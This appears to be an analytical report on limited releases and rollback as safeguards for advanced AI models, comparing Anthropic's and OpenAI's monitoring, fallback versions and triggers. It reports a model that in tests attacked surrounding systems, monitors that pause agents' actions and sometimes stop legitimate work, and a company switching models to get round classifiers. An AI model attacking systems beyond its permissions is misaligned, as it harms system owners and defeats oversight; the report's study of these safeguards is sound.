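Vetted users don't use a model the way the public does. A security engineer who uses Mythos to scan code is unlikely to tell it about suicidal thoughts. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's evaluations had found these regressions before release, but the Glasswing partners would probably never have noticed them. Anthropic had chosen the partners because they wanted to protect their systems, so they were also unlikely to try to misuse the model.

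A developer can partly fix this by running two trials, one with experts who look for dangerous abilities and another with a random 1% of ordinary users. The second trial would include some malicious people, so the developer would need working safeguards before starting it.

A trial of any size can miss harm that develops slowly. Several of the lawsuits over ChatGPT describe conversations that continued for months before a death. A six-week trial is too short to show a harm that takes four months to develop. President Trump's June executive order allows the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, which is also too short. A developer can watch for early signs, such as growing emotional dependence, but it has to know which signs to look for.

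Competition pushes developers to shorten each stage. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By November it was planning to give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The head start from a limited stage shrinks as the stage goes on. Developers also want revenue, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cyber tools as critical to its business.

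But competition doesn't always prevent delays. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, while the company was under pressure from investors. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

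Limited access also concentrates the benefits. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos at the time, at most one in a thousand of those that would need such tools. Large companies that got access first could repair their systems first. In April, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI still had to choose whom to admit first to its own programme.

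The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports some security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put even vetted defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. An internal Anthropic test gives some idea of how strict such limits can be. In 50 attempts at offensive tasks, Anthropic's lowest tier blocked 46 at some point, while its middle tier blocked none and completed 34. The researchers' complaint is strongest where attackers already have a comparable model. Where they don't, the restrictions hinder attackers more than defenders.

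Developers can let people benefit from a model without giving them access to it. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, and OpenAI's staff search open-source code for flaws and send maintainers the fixes. This helps people who depend on that software, but the developer still decides which software to prioritise.

### What would make rollback a reliable safeguard?

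Even with a limited release, a developer can count on rollback only if four other conditions hold. Its monitoring must be able to detect the harm in question. It needs a version to return to that doesn't have the fault. Its staff must have practised the procedure, including the decision to roll back, and it must have set in advance the trigger for acting.

The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly shown.

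| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that can see the harm | Partly: it detected the 2025 espionage campaign, but after the hackers had broken in | Partly: a monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task; the company was slow to recognise the Hugging Face attack |
| A safe version to return to | Yes for Fable 5: Opus 4.8 took over many customers' work in June | Yes for GPT-4o's flattery; less clear for Astra |
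| A rehearsed procedure | A real withdrawal in under five hours, under government order; no published drill | A real rollback in about a day; no published drill |
| A trigger fixed in advance | A draft severity scale for jailbreaks, with no deadline for confirming how severe one is | A one-hour rule for its research systems and automatic stops for single tasks; no published rule for withdrawing a model |

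The evidence on monitoring is strongest for hacking, where both companies check requests as they arrive. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's monitor for Astra pauses a suspicious action until the user reviews it, and in the API it stops the task. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work. Such monitoring could catch a model that breaks into a system it has no permission to enter, but not a conversation that slowly deepens someone's delusions. A developer would therefore have to show separately for each harm that monitoring works as a safeguard.

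A developer also can't easily guarantee that the earlier version is safe. If Astra developed a serious fault, OpenAI's obvious fallback would be GPT-5.6 Sol, which was much more likely than Astra to attack surrounding systems in OpenAI's tests. Sol is less capable, so it might do less damage when it misbehaved, but returning to it would replace Astra's fault with a different problem. Older models can also have weaker safeguards, which is why Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 when Fable's classifiers interfered with its work. Before relying on an older model, a developer should retest it against current jailbreaks and attackers.

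Rollback also works only if all four conditions hold at the same time. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding in an emergency, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. A developer may therefore be fairly confident about each condition and still have an unreliable rollback.

A limited release is a good time to test rollback, because a mistake then affects few people. The old model is still running for everyone else, so the developer can easily move the trial group back to it. The developer could also plant a harmless fault that only a few staff know about and measure how long the others take to notice it, agree that it meets the trigger for rollback and complete the switch. If that takes nine days, as long as OpenAI took to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the developer can fix the procedure before opening the model to everyone.
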